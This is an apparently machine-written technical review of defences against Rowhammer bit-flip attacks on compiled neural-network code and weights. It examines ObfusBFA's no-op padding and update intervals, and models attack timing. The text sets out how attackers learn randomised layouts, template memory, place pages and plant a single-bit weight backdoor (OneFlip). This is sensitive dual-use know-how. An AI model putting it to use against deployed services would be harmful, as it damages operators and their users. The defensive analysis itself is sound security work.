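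Inserting random no-ops is an old technique from automated software diversity, which gives copies of a program different internal forms so that an attack prepared on one copy fails on another. *SoK*, a 2014 survey by Larsen, Homescu and colleagues, traces the idea back at least two decades and explains that many attacks depend on precise knowledge of the target, which diversity makes uncertain. Much of this research aims to stop code-reuse attacks, in which an attacker strings together fragments of a program's own code and needs to know where they are.

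General diversity tools do not search for critical bits. A patch proposed for LLVM in 2014 would by default have inserted a no-op before each instruction with 50% probability. Li and colleagues counted 843,724 instructions in OpenBLAS. In a library with that many instructions, the patch would add about 420,000 bytes, roughly nine times the largest increase under ObfusBFA.

Yan and colleagues argue that general diversity does not suit this problem. Some of its techniques, such as replacing an instruction with an equivalent one, may leave vulnerable bits in place. Without a search, the tool has to alter the whole program, which could slow down optimised mathematics libraries.

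The first objection does not apply to no-ops. As for the second, Homescu, Neisius and colleagues, in *Profile-guided Automated Software Diversity* (2013), had already found a way to limit the slowdown. They measured which parts of a program run most often and put most of the no-ops in the other parts. They reported that this reduced the slowdown from a maximum of 25% to about 1% while preserving the protection against code reuse.

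The same approach could work against bit flips, because padding in a rarely used function also moves the heavily used functions after it. An operator could then replace the long search with padding in rarely used code and one random block at the start. This would give up the guarantee that no listed jump lands on an old vulnerable position, but that guarantee covers only a small share of the vulnerable bits in a compiled model. Nobody appears to have tested this combination against bit-flip attacks, and the 1% figure was not measured on mathematics libraries for neural networks, so an operator would have to measure both the protection and the overhead.

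### Defences that move weights more often

ObfusBFA proposes updating the binary every ten minutes, but none of its experiments test that schedule. Each one compares a padded binary with the original, and none keeps a service running through a series of updates while an attacker tries to keep up. The results support the claim that a new layout defeats an attack based on the old one, but the paper offers only an argument for the claim that regular updates stop an attacker who keeps learning.

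Two related defences move weights much more often. *HammerDodger* (Gongye, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reorders a network's channels, the groups of weights that each produce one part of a layer's output. Swapping two channels in a layer also swaps their outputs, and the next layer still computes the right result if its weights are swapped to match. Since weights are data, HammerDodger can do this in the memory of a running model, without a new file or a restart.

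Gongye and colleagues recommend shuffling about once a second. They assume a very strong attacker who locates the target bit immediately after each shuffle but then needs dozens of seconds to prepare the memory and flip it, so the next shuffle would always come first. One shuffle took between 2.4 and 14.4 milliseconds for the three models they tested, and throughput fell by 0.8% to 1.4%.

HammerDodger also found that shuffling alone kept average accuracy high under attack, but in some trials a misplaced flip hit an important weight by chance and accuracy fell sharply. It therefore keeps 20 reference images and regularly compares the model's current outputs for them with the correct ones. If the average difference exceeds a threshold, it reloads the model from disk, which took 26 to 210 milliseconds. ObfusBFA has no comparable monitor.

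*DeepShuffle*, by Luo, Rakin and colleagues, also reorders channels, but to defend against a different kind of fault injection. It protects models on cloud FPGAs (chips with reconfigurable circuits) when several customers share one chip. An attacker's circuit can suddenly draw so much power that the voltage drops, which corrupts another customer's weights as they move from external memory to the chip. The attacker finds the most damaging moments by trial and error, which works only if the weights arrive in the same order every time. DeepShuffle changes this order for every inference (each run of the model on an input). It adds only 2.4% to 2.8% to the running time because it just rearranges the pointers that determine which weights to fetch next.

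The number of possible channel orders overstates the uncertainty about where a single bit is. A layer with 64 channels has 64! orders, a number with 90 digits, but if a defence shuffles only the output channels, each can be in just 64 places, so a given weight stays where it was with a probability of 1/64. If the defence also shuffles 64 input channels independently, the probability falls to 1/4,096, the same as for a uniformly random byte offset within a page.

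Another approach moves data between physical locations inside the memory chip. *DNN-Defender* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) proposes such swaps to make targeted attacks on quantised models no more effective than random ones. The table compares the methods that work in software or at the model level.

| Method | What moves | How often | Reported change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObfusBFA, code | Instructions within the file | At each rebuild | −13.2% to +5.0% |
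| ObfusBFA, weights | Weights within the model | At each load | +5% to +7% in the larger attacks |
| Profile-guided no-ops | Instructions within the file | At each build | About +1% |
| HammerDodger | Weights in memory | About every second | Throughput 0.8% to 1.4% lower |
| DeepShuffle | Order in which weights reach the chip | At every inference | +2.4% to +2.8% |

Luo and colleagues also tested how shuffling frequency affects protection. They counted the attack rounds needed to reduce a small image classifier to about 12% accuracy, close to random guessing among ten classes.

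| Shuffling | Rounds of attack needed |
|---|---|
| At every inference | 193 |
| At every second inference | 93 |
| At every fifth inference | 73 |
| Never | 16 |

Shuffling half as often halved the number of rounds the attack needed, although even the slowest schedule made the attack more than four times as long as it was without a defence. Each round had 10,240 trial inferences, so shuffling at every fifth inference still changed the order about 2,000 times per round. Protection still fell because this attacker learns a little from each trial and benefits whenever the order stays the same for several trials in a row. The update interval should therefore be compared with the time the attacker needs to learn something useful, which may be much shorter than the whole attack. For a rebuilt binary, that is the time needed to discover the current layout and use it.

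## How could an attacker learn the current layout?

Yan and colleagues assume that the attacker never sees the padded files. Yet they propose regular updates because a sophisticated attacker might reverse engineer the padded code and find the vulnerable bits again. That attacker would first need to obtain the code or some trace of it. Whether updates help depends on how the layout leaks and how long the leak takes.

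An attacker needs only twelve well-chosen yes-or-no answers to identify a byte's offset within its 4,096-byte page, since 4,096 is 2^12. Nearby instructions are then easier to find too, because their shifts differ by only a few no-ops.

### Reading the new file

The quickest way to learn the layout is to read the new library. Padding leaves the original instructions in the same order, so a program can line up the new file with the public version, which the attacker already has, and list the new position of every vulnerable jump. No study appears to have timed this, but OpenBLAS is only about 13 megabytes, so the comparison should take seconds. The attacker can write the program in advance and run it after every update, so a more random layout doesn't help against an attacker who can read the library.

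Linux distributions normally let every user read shared libraries, because many programs use the same copy. If an operator gives the padded library the same permissions, every process that can access its directory can read each new layout.

A process with read permission can also map the file into its own memory, so that the attacker and the victim share the same physical pages in the page cache. FrameFlip, the attack on OpenBLAS by Li and colleagues, exploits the page cache to get the vulnerable page into a suitable place in memory. Read permission can therefore help an attacker position the page as well as find the offset.

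According to Chen and colleagues, two attacks on weights, DeepHammer and T-BFA, work only if the attacker can read the victim's file. Their own attack on compiled models requires neither a readable file nor a library that attacker and victim share, because the attacker's substitute models have the same code layout. The operator therefore needs to randomise the layout and keep the file private, since an attacker can learn a fixed layout from substitute models and a randomised one from a readable file.

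Li and colleagues write that static linking would stop FrameFlip from finding the code's physical location, because other programs could no longer call the library functions inside the victim's program. They say the attack might at most crash the victim. This argument holds only if the attacker cannot open the program file, because an executable also has pages in the page cache, and any process with read permission can map them.

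Static linking makes it easier to keep the code private. Linux can run a program that the service's account may execute but not read, whereas the account must be able to read a separate library to load it. A customer's plug-in running under that account can then read the layout from the library.

The layout also exists outside the finished file. The compiler reads a list of no-op positions that describes the layout completely. Intermediate build files, backups and crash dumps (copies of a program's memory saved after a failure) can also reveal it. An operator has to restrict access to the list and all of these files.

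### Decompiling a copy

A model decompiler reconstructs a neural network from its executable. It needs a copy of that file, so it cannot reveal a layout that is hidden from the attacker. It helps an attacker who has the file but does not know which model it contains.

*Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (2022) presents such a tool, BTD, and gives its running times on a server with 256 gigabytes of memory:

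| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Identifying the operation that each function performs | About 1 second |
| Recovering how the operations connect | A few seconds |
| Tracing how data moves through the program | Minutes to hours |
| Deriving formulas and extracting the weights | Usually several minutes |

For six of the seven models in the main test, its recompiled reconstructions matched the originals on every test input without correction. The exception, ResNet-18, needed automatic repairs in one configuration and a manual repair in another.

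*NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) later found BTD less dependable on unfamiliar files. About 58% of BTD's training data for TVM also appeared in its test data. With the two separated, BTD often misidentified operations, especially in files from other compiler versions. *NeuroDeX* also reports that DnD, another decompiler, is limited in the size of model it can handle because its program analysis requires heavy computation, and that NeuroScope, a decompiler from 2025, supports only 12 types of operation. Both DnD and NeuroScope work on several processor types but handle compiler optimisations poorly.

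NeuroDeX uses large language models to interpret the code and does not need the compiler version. Li, Meng and their co-workers tested it on 96 executables. It identified 99.2% of the operations in TVM files and 97.6% in Glow files. After error correction, every model it recovered from the 88 unquantised files gave the right results. For the eight quantised files, the recovered models' average accuracy was 72%. The attacker must be able to run the executable and observe its memory.

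Padding probably does little to hinder these tools. BTD looks for the mathematical relationships that the code computes, which no-ops do not change, although nobody appears to have tested it on padded files. BTD's slowest step can take hours, but an attacker can decompile one old copy and reuse the result even if the service updates every ten minutes, because the model's structure and weights stay the same. The attacker then needs only the new positions, and lining up two files is much easier than decompiling one.

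The threat model in *NeuroDeX* also shows why each machine should have its own layout. In it, the attacker can extract the complete executable from an edge device. If an operator sends the same new build to every device, a customer who takes one apart learns the layout on all of them. The same applies to replicas of a cloud service (running instances of the same model) that share a build. Building a separate OpenBLAS for each replica takes only about a second of computing time.

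### Side channels

An attacker who cannot read the file may still observe side effects of running it, called side channels, such as changes in timing, cache use or power consumption. Yan and colleagues give several reasons why they do not consider side channels a practical threat to ObfusBFA.

They argue that existing side-channel attacks on machine-learning accelerators can distinguish layers or large computational steps, but not individual bits. This may be true of the attacks they have in mind, but code-level bit-flip attacks target programs on ordinary CPUs, which have different side channels. A CPU's cache stores recently used memory in blocks, typically of 64 bytes on x86 processors. By timing its own memory accesses, a process can sometimes tell which part of a shared cache another process has used. On common x86 processors, the part of the cache that a block can occupy depends on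 the block's offset within its page, which is what the attacker wants to know.

A page contains 64 such blocks, so a clean observation of the block containing the vulnerable jump could reduce 4,096 possible offsets to 64. In practice, the attacker would see many blocks in use at once, along with noise from other programs, and would have to match the pattern to the known code. Yan and colleagues did not measure how well this works on a padded library. The channel may be too noisy, but evidence from accelerators cannot establish whether it is.

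They next argue that an attacker who averages many noisy measurements would at best learn the layout before padding, which the attacker already knows. This is plausible, at least roughly, when the measurements come from many different layouts, because the random shifts partly cancel out. Even then, the average would include the typical amount of padding, so it would be a better starting point for guessing the current layout than the original file.

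Between two updates, however, the layout stays the same, and averaging repeated measurements reduces the noise but does not remove the padding. ResNet-50 takes about 1.08 seconds per image, so an attacker can collect about 555 measurements in ten minutes. If they are independent, averaging them reduces random noise by a factor of √555, or about 24. The smaller ResNet-20 takes about 66 milliseconds per image in the same test program, which allows about 9,100 measurements in the same time and a reduction by a factor of 95. More frequent updates help by leaving the attacker fewer measurements to average, but those measurements still contain information about the new layout.

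Yan and colleagues also reproduced a model-extraction attack and report that it achieved "only 0.7% recovery accuracy" for bit locations. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2023) had designed the attack, described in *Mercury*, for Nvidia's open-source deep-learning accelerator. It assumes that attacker and victim share an FPGA. When the accelerator is under heavy load, the voltage on the chip drops slightly, and a sensor in the attacker's part of the chip records these drops. The 2023 team collected recordings for 160 randomly generated networks and trained a model to translate a recording into a sequence of layers. The model's error rate was below 1%, and the attacker needed to record only one run of the victim's network.

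This attack outputs a list of layers, with no weights, memory addresses or processor instructions. The researchers left the remote extraction of weights to future work. The attack's poor performance at locating bits is therefore unsurprising. The ObfusBFA paper does not explain how the attack was adapted to this task, what hardware it ran on or what counted as a correct answer.

Without these details, 0.7% is hard to interpret. If the task was to pick the right offset out of 4,096, a random guess would succeed 0.02% of the time, and 0.7% would be almost thirty times better than chance. If the task was to pick one of 85 listed jumps, chance would be 1.2%, and the attack did worse. Either way, the result is weak evidence about x86 code, because an attacker on an ordinary server has no voltage sensor inside the processor but may share its caches, and the experiment did not test attacks through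 shared caches.

*Mercury* (Yan et al.) also weakens the general claim that side channels are too coarse, because it lists four earlier attacks on accelerators that did recover weights. Those attacks required physical access or malicious circuits in the victim's hardware, and the three with a reported number of runs needed between 10,000 and 60,000. The detail a side channel reveals therefore depends on the attacker's access and the number of runs. The threat model here excludes physical access but allows repeated observation.

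### Reading memory with Rowhammer

Rowhammer can also reveal data. Derya, Tol and Sunar (2024), in *Fault++Probe*, discuss two ways of doing this.

The older method, RAMBleed, leaves the victim's memory intact. Whether a cell flips can depend on the data in neighbouring rows, so an attacker can watch cells in its own memory and infer the victim's bits nearby. According to Derya and colleagues, the method needs two copies of the victim's data in suitable positions and recovers each bit only with some probability. They also found that flips on their DDR4 memory depended on the contents of the whole row, and concluded that the method would not work on DDR4 systems. Code is also harder to read with RAMBleed because the page cache normally holds only one physical copy of a file.

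One method uses flips in the victim's memory as a test. Suppose a memory cell can change only from 1 to 0. If hammering it disturbs the victim, the victim's bit must have been 1. If repeated hammering has no effect, the bit was probably 0. The attacker needs some visible sign of a disturbance, such as an error message or a delay.

The researchers tested this on a server that used a secret 256-bit key to sign its connections. To protect against Rowhammer, the server checked each signature before sending it, but the failed connections revealed which bit flips had worked. By repeating each test hundreds of times, they recovered the key without errors at an average of 22 bits per hour. At that speed, a full key takes about 11.6 hours.

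This rate would be too slow against model code that is re-randomised every ten minutes. An attacker would obtain fewer than four bits between updates and would need at least 33 minutes to obtain the twelve that identify an offset. Fewer bits are enough if the padding makes some offsets more likely than others. For ResNet-50's library, the bell-shaped distribution estimated earlier, with a standard deviation of 183 bytes, has an uncertainty of about 9.6 bits, which would take 26 minutes to resolve.

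Reading code would probably be even slower. Derya and colleagues ran the victim program repeatedly, so each run could start with an undamaged key. With a library, the attacker must wait for a clean copy to replace the damaged page in the page cache before repeating the test. But the rate of 22 bits per hour comes from one experiment on a desktop computer, and better techniques could be faster.

The same paper describes how to find a random offset within a page. Linux shifts the position of a program's stack in steps of 16 bytes, so a secret value stored there has a different offset in each run. The attacker knows the offset of the flippable cell, so if hammering it disturbs the victim, some part of the secret must have been at that offset. For a value of up to 16 bytes, this identifies exactly which bit the attacker hit. For a longer value of n bytes, where n is a multiple of 16, the chance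 of identifying the bit is 16/n. The paper proposes this method but reports no experiment. The method closely resembles finding the offset of a padded instruction, although the results would be more ambiguous for code because a disturbance could come from any of its many sensitive bits.

### Watching trial flips

The attacker can also flip a bit where the vulnerable jump might be and check the effect. Chen and colleagues' attacker does this with unpadded executables, sending the service an ordinary query after each flip to see whether the flip worked, crashed the program or did nothing. A model service cannot fully follow Derya and colleagues' recommendation to hide the effects of faults from outsiders, because its customers have to see its answers.

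With a padded executable, most trial flips reveal very little, because nearly all of them have the same result. If a flip ruins the model with probability q and otherwise has no visible effect, the average information from one flip, in bits, is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

If about 1% of flips ruin a compiled model, as estimated earlier, each flip gives the attacker about 0.08 bits of information about the layout. The attacker would need about 150 flips to collect twelve bits. By then, the probability of having ruined the model by accident would be about 78%, so most attackers of this kind would succeed by luck before they had worked out the layout. Crashes would give the attacker some more information and reduce the number of flips needed.

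Hardware limits the number of trials further. Chen and colleagues assume that current techniques can flip only one bit per physical page until the program crashes and restarts. Their TVM executable of ResNet-50 for small photographs has about 39 kilobytes of scanned code, or roughly ten pages. Ten flips, one per page, would yield less than one bit of information about the layout.

Restarting the service from the same file removes this limit, because the attacker gets clean pages and can build on what the earlier flips revealed. After an unexplained crash, an operator should therefore switch to a new layout at once instead of restarting the old file. Keeping a spare build ready would avoid extra delay.

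### Which of these attackers do updates stop?

An update helps if it arrives before the attacker has learned the layout and used it. The table compares the possible leaks with a ten-minute update interval.

| Source of the leak | Evidence on speed | Effect of ten-minute updates |
|---|---|---|
| Read access to every new file | Not timed, probably seconds | Little, unless the flip itself takes longer than the interval |
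| A single copy, such as an old backup | Not timed, probably seconds | Makes the copy out of date |
| Cache or timing measurements | Not measured on padded code | Limits the number of measurements |
| Fault++Probe | 22 bits per hour, for a cryptographic key | Probably removes the layout before the attacker knows it |
| Trial flips | No timing for learning a layout | Discards what the attacker has learned, but not the chance of an accidental hit |

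Periodic updates therefore work best against attackers who learn slowly or whose information is old. Fault++Probe is the only one of these methods with a measured rate for recovering hidden bits, and that rate is low enough for a ten-minute interval. The case for updates as a defence against cache attacks is weaker, because nobody appears to have measured how quickly these attacks can recover the layout of padded model code. Before relying on a particular interval, an operator could test this on its own hardware by checking how much of a known layout another process can recover in that time.

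An attacker who can read every new file learns the layout almost immediately, however often the service re-randomises the binary. More frequent updates can then help only by interrupting the attacker while they place the page or hammer the memory. Removing read access forces the attacker back to the slower methods and uses none of the service's computing time.

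## How long does an attack take, and what must be redone after an update?

Learning the layout takes up only part of an attack. Published times for Rowhammer attacks range from 24 seconds to a few days, largely because researchers start and stop timing at different points. An operator choosing an update interval needs to know whether each figure covers work that the attacker must repeat after an update.

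| Part of the attack | What the attacker does | Effect of an update |
|---|---|---|
| Memory preparation | Works out how addresses map onto the memory chips, then templates the memory | None |
| Layout work | Learns the layout, chooses a vulnerable bit and matches it to a flippable cell | The attacker has to redo most of it |
| Placement and hammering | Gets the victim's page onto the matching physical page and flips the bit | The attacker has to repeat it, as at every attempt |

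Many papers divide an attack into an offline phase, which the attacker can finish in advance, and an online phase against the running victim. This division can mislead a defender because templating and the search for vulnerable bits both count as offline work, yet an update moves the chosen bits without invalidating the template.

### Memory preparation

Templating is usually the slowest part. In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) attacked the quantised weights of neural networks on a desktop computer with DDR3, an older type of memory. They hammered each row for 190 milliseconds and needed about five hours per bank, a section of memory with 32,768 rows. Each bank contained 35,000 to 47,000 flippable cells. The module had 16 banks, so testing them all in sequence would take about 80 hours. They also report that templating all of the attacker's own memory takes "up to a few hours", which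 fits the other figures only if the attacker holds a small part of the module.

An attack on code can start long before the template is complete. A flippable cell can be at any of the 32,768 bit positions in a page and flip in one of two directions, giving 65,536 combinations. If all combinations are equally common, an attacker who needs a particular one must find 65,536 cells on average. At the 2.2 flips per second that Yao and colleagues observed, this would take about 8.3 hours. If any of nine bits would do, as with the nine OpenBLAS branches that were among the most damaging for every classifier, it would take about 55 minutes.

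A complete template is more valuable against a service that keeps changing its layout. The DDR3 module had about 600,000 flippable cells, or roughly nine for each combination. Wherever an update moved a vulnerable bit, the attacker would almost certainly have already recorded a matching cell, but would still have to obtain the physical page containing it.

Templating a graphics card has taken much longer. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) tested four banks of an Nvidia RTX A6000 with error correction switched off, spending 30 hours on each. They found eight flippable cells, or one per 15 hours of testing. The card has 192 to 384 banks, depending on how it divides its memory channels, so testing them all one after another would take 8 to 16 months. The same tests produced no flips on an A100 or a laptop's RTX 3080.

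The attacker can still use the template after an update. It also survives a reboot, but some cells may need retesting because memory controllers can scramble data before storing it, using a random value generated at startup. Yao and colleagues found that after a reboot, some cells that had turned ones into zeros now turned zeros into ones. The positions of the cells stayed the same, so the attacker had to retest only the cells at useful positions, which took minutes instead of hours.

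The address mapping can last longer still, because it depends on the processor type and the arrangement of the memory modules, not on the individual chips. Yao and colleagues used a mapping that other researchers had published. An attacker who moves to another machine of the same type can keep the mapping but needs a new template.

### Layout work

Before matching bits to cells, the attacker has to find out which bits are worth flipping. According to Li and colleagues, one earlier method would have needed about 942 days on a 488-node computing cluster to find a single damaging bit in the weights of a model with 138 million parameters. DeepHammer instead ranks weights by their gradients and takes about two minutes to produce a set of bits that the machine's memory can flip. FrameFlip's search for harmful branches in OpenBLAS takes "tens of minutes".

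After re-randomisation, an attacker, like the operator, can still reuse the list of harmful jumps from the previous build, and only has to find where those jumps are now. They can then match a jump to a cell by looking up an offset in the template, which a computer can do almost instantly.

An attack on weights takes a little more work to repeat. DeepHammer takes the available cells into account when it chooses which weights to attack, so the attacker would have to rerun the search for each new arrangement of dummy neurons. The search takes two minutes, which would still fit into a ten-minute interval.

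Almost all of the delay that an update causes to an attack on code therefore comes from learning the new layout. The searches that took researchers minutes or hours do not add to the delay.

### Placement and hammering

Yao and colleagues report times for three attacks on the image classifier VGG-16. Flipping 13 bits took 66 seconds, 18 bits took 82 seconds and 20 bits took 96 seconds. They call these figures "hammer time", and Abumandour and colleagues treat them as the duration of the whole attack after templating. The online phase took less than ten minutes for all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

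An attack on code needs only one flip. The three VGG-16 figures fit either about five seconds per flip, or about four seconds per flip plus a fixed ten seconds. On that machine, a single flip might therefore take between 5 and 15 seconds.

More recent attacks on weights are similarly fast. On a server with DDR4 memory, CoarseHammer, the attack by Abumandour and colleagues, takes 24 to 32 seconds after templating and hammers 32 pages in that time, or about one per second. On the graphics card, Lin and colleagues made 50 attempts on each model in about 30 minutes, or one every 36 seconds. They moved the victim's weights by a random distance before each attempt, so they did not need to know the layout. With one well-placed cell, eight attempts, which take about five minutes at that rate, were enough to destroy more than 99% of the accuracy of five image classifiers on average.

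Reducing the number of bit flips shortens an attack only if each attempt works. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes OneFlip, an attack that plants a backdoor in a model by flipping a single bit in its weights. On average, the altered models gave the attacker's chosen answer for 99.6% of inputs containing a certain trigger, and their accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed.

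In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried OneFlip on three DDR4 modules and got worse results because hammering also flipped other cells in the same pages. On the module with the most flippable cells, the backdoor in the ResNet-20 classifier worked for only 67% of triggered inputs, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from 90% to 64%. An attacker who spoils a model this way may have to wait for the victim to load a clean copy before trying again.

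ROBBIN, Roy and colleagues' own backdoor attack, takes these unwanted flips into account when it chooses pages. It has a success rate of about 90% on all three modules, but probably takes much longer. It hammers between 18 and 130 pages, each for 500 refresh cycles. If a cycle lasts the usual 64 milliseconds, each page takes 32 seconds, and hammering the pages one at a time takes about 10 to 70 minutes. The attack might not finish within a ten-minute interval even if the attacker knew the layout from the start.

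The table brings together the published times. Those in the last column for GPUHammer and ROBBIN are the estimates explained above.

| Attack | Hardware | Templating | Choosing bits | Placement and hammering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHammer | Desktop processor, DDR3 | About 5 hours per bank | About 2 minutes | 66–96 seconds for 13–20 flips |
| FrameFlip | Desktop processor, DDR4 | Done in advance, no time given | Tens of minutes | No time given |
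| GPUHammer | RTX A6000, GDDR6, no error correction | 30 hours per bank | Not needed | About 36 seconds per attempt |
| CoarseHammer | Server, DDR4 | Done in advance, not in the total | No search for individual bits | 24–32 seconds for 32 pages |
| ROBBIN | Desktop processor, DDR4 | Once per machine, no time given | No time given | About 10–70 minutes for 18–130 pages |

The missing figures for FrameFlip matter most here because it attacks the kind of library that ObfusBFA rebuilds. FrameFlip uses an older placement method that depends partly on chance. According to Yao and colleagues, Gruss and others showed that a single flip in a victim's memory can take a few days, apparently with the same method. Yao and colleagues describe their own placement as an order of magnitude faster than the best version of that method at the time.

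It is uncertain whether an attacker could place a page of private code as quickly, because none of the times in the table is for a page from a file that the attacker cannot read. DeepHammer needs read access to the victim's weight file, and CoarseHammer places pages that hold weights in the victim's heap. Chen and colleagues' attacks on compiled models suggest that placing a page of private code is possible.

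An update also undoes an attack that has already succeeded. The new process runs code from a new file, so the flipped bit in the old copy no longer affects it. Roy and colleagues similarly note that weights return to normal when the service reloads the model from disk. The attacker has to place the page and hammer it again to restore the damage.

Restarts can also make placement easier. CoarseHammer places its pages while the victim is loading a model, so every update that starts a new process and reloads the model gives the attacker another chance. A service updated every ten minutes loads its model 144 times a day, while one that runs for weeks without a restart offers very few chances. CoarseHammer does not show that the same approach works for code, but an operator should not assume that restarts only hinder an attacker.

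### When does templating time protect a service?

Roy and colleagues assume that the attacker templates a machine once and reuses the results in every attack on it. Their measurements support this assumption. Short periods of hammering produced different numbers of flips each time, but after 500 refresh cycles the results became stable across ten repetitions. A cell that flips during templating is therefore likely to flip again in the attack.

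On a machine that runs for months, even 80 hours of templating is a short, one-off step. The attacker can do it before the victim's service arrives, and because it takes place in the attacker's own memory, the service's operator may see no sign of it. An operator who keeps a service on the same machine for a long time should therefore plan for an attacker who already has a template, and leave templating out of the estimated attack time.

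Templating adds to the attack time when the service moves to a machine that the attacker has not yet tested. According to Roy and colleagues, even memory chips of the same type from the same manufacturer can have very different flippable cells. In about one gigabyte of each of their three modules, between 7.1% and 60.9% of the pages were vulnerable. The old template is useless on the new machine, so the attacker has to get a process running there and template again. Replacing the memory modules in the existing machine also makes the old template useless and forces the attacker to repeat the templating.

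How much time the operator gains by moving a service to another machine depends on the memory and the number of useful targets. On memory like that used in DeepHammer, estimates range from about 55 minutes to more than eight hours. Services that run on short-lived machines might disappear before the attacker is ready. But the operator gains nothing if the service returns to a machine the attacker has already tested, or if the attacker has rented space on many of the provider's machines and templated them all in advance.

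Because a template remains useful over time, the operator can also benefit from making one. Roy and colleagues propose keeping a model's weights off all pages known to contain flippable cells. On one of their modules, this restored ResNet-20's accuracy to 91% and reduced the backdoor's success rate to the level that the trigger pattern achieves without any flipped bits. However, it made between 7.1% of memory on the best module and 60.9% on the worst unavailable to the model. Excluding only the pages with the most flippable cells would leave more memory usable. Any flippable cell missing from the operator's template remains available for an attack.

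### Laser and voltage faults

An attacker who has the device in hand can cause faults without Rowhammer, for instance with a laser or by disturbing the supply voltage. Roy and colleagues note that laser attacks need special equipment and an opened chip. As with templating, the attacker does not have to repeat this preparation after an update, because the circuits stay where they are.

A Rowhammer flip stays in memory, but a laser or voltage fault often disturbs a computation at one moment, so the attacker has to hit the right instant instead of the right page. Extra no-ops change that instant, but it stays roughly the same each time the device runs the same binary on the same input. The attacker can therefore adjust the timing by trial and error between updates. The voltage attacks that DeepShuffle defends against work in a similar way.

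An attacker who has the device may also be able to prevent updates by disconnecting it from the network. The layout then stays the same for as long as the attacker needs, whatever interval the operator has chosen.

### Why ten minutes?

Yan and colleagues suggest re-randomising every ten minutes as an example, but do not derive this interval from a measurement. They argue that it is frequent enough because an attacker needs a long time to flip bits, for example "multiple hours with Rowhammer". They cite no source for the Rowhammer figure.

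The first version of the paper, from June 2025, also gives a much shorter time. In its security analysis, Yan and colleagues write that the attacker "may spend dozens of seconds" flipping the bits, apparently citing *DeepHammer*. The revised version omits this figure but still gives the figure in hours.

Reported attack times of hours and of dozens of seconds can both be correct if they describe different parts of an attack. Templating takes hours, while placement and hammering take dozens of seconds. *DeepHammer* reports both times. An older placement method could also explain the figure of hours.

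Neither figure justifies an interval of ten minutes. The hours spent on templating do not help the defender after an update, because the attacker keeps the template. The attacker must spend the dozens of seconds again after every update, but they are much shorter than the interval. An attacker who already knew the layout could fit six to nine attacks of DeepHammer's length into ten minutes, or 18 to 25 of CoarseHammer's.

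The first version concludes that the attacker cannot keep up, because an attack takes dozens of seconds and an update takes less than one. It should have compared the attack time with how long each build stays in use. Fast builds make frequent updates possible, but if the operator produces a new library in one second and then runs it for ten minutes, the attacker has ten minutes. The argument would suit a defence such as HammerDodger, which moves weights about once a second.

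The argument based on how many hours an attack takes would hold if every update also moved the service to a machine that the attacker had not templated. It might also hold if placing a page of private code turned out to take hours. Yan and colleagues do not claim that either is true, and they do not discuss what happens when the service moves.

The attacker must also learn the new layout, and neither version of the paper measures how long that takes. If placement and hammering take 66 to 96 seconds, learning the layout must take more than about eight and a half minutes for a ten-minute interval to prevent a successful attack. With CoarseHammer's times, the threshold is about nine and a half minutes.

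An attacker who can read each new library can probably finish well within this limit, but Fault++Probe takes at least 26 minutes, which is far too long. Nobody appears to have measured whether cache attacks can finish in time.

The side-channel attack that Yan and colleagues reproduced comes closest to filling this gap, but they report only how often it recovered a bit's location, not how long each recovery took.

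## How should the update interval be chosen?

The best interval depends on *a*, the time an attacker needs to do harm again after an update. This includes the time to learn the new layout, get the right page onto a suitable physical page, and flip the bit. It excludes templating, which the attacker does once per machine. Nobody appears to have measured *a* for re-randomised model code, so an operator has to work out how well an interval would perform for different assumed values of *a*.

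### If every attack takes the same time

Suppose the attacker notices each update at once and starts again immediately. If *a* is shorter than the update interval T, the attack succeeds in every interval. If *a* is longer than T, it never succeeds, because each update wipes out the attacker's progress before the attack finishes.

An attack then succeeds if it takes less time than the interval T and fails if it takes longer. Cutting T from ten minutes to five therefore stops an attack that takes eight minutes, but not one that takes 90 seconds.

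Hiding the schedule helps only a little. An attacker who cannot tell when updates happen starts at a random point in the interval T, and an attack that takes time *a* succeeds with probability 1 − *a*/T, as long as *a* is below T. For a 90-second attack and a ten-minute interval, that is 85%. Updates are also hard to hide from a process on the same machine. In the CoarseHammer attack on weights, Abumandour and colleagues tracked the victim's loading through process statistics that any Linux user can read.

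### If the attack time varies

Real attacks involve luck, so *a* will differ from one attempt to the next. Let F(t) be the probability that an attack takes at most time t. In each interval, the attacker succeeds with probability F(T). If every update forces a completely fresh start, the probability of at least one success within n intervals is

P = 1 − (1 − F(T))^n.

How much the updates help depends on the shape of F. They do not delay the attack at all if *a* has an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of success in the next minute is the same however long the attacker has been trying. The attacker then accumulates no progress that an update could destroy. In this case F(T) = 1 − e^(−λT), where 1/λ is the average attack time, and the formula becomes 1 − e^(−λnT), which depends only on the total time nT. With an average of two hours, the attacker has a 63% chance of success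 within two hours, with or without an update every ten minutes. Random flips that eventually hit something important work roughly like this.

Updates delay an attack that has to complete several steps in order. Suppose that the attacker first has to learn the layout and then has to flip the bit, and that each stage takes an exponentially distributed time with an average of one hour. Without updates, the attack takes two hours on average. With t in hours,

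F(t) = 1 − e^(−t)(1 + t).

For T = 10 minutes, F(T) is only 1.24%, because both stages have to finish within the same ten minutes. The attacker needs about 80 intervals on average. The table gives the results for other intervals. The average time is T/F(T), which counts the last interval in full.

| Update interval | Chance of success per interval | Average time to success | Chance of success within a day |
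|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.014% | 121 hours | 17.9% |
| 5 minutes | 0.33% | 25.4 hours | 61.2% |
| 10 minutes | 1.24% | 13.4 hours | 83.5% |
| 30 minutes | 9.0% | 5.5 hours | 98.9% |
| 60 minutes | 26.4% | 3.8 hours | 99.9% |

A ten-minute interval makes the attack almost seven times slower, but it still succeeds within a day about five times out of six. For short intervals, halving the interval roughly doubles the average time to success. To push the chance of a successful attack within a day below 1%, the operator would have to update about every three seconds, which leaves little time to build a library and start a new process.

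The number of stages in an attack matters as much as its average duration. If the same two hours consisted of three stages averaging 40 minutes each, a ten-minute interval would raise the average time to success to 77 hours and lower the daily chance of success to about 27%. If the attack always took exactly two hours, it would never succeed against a ten-minute interval. An operator therefore needs to know more than the average duration to choose an interval.

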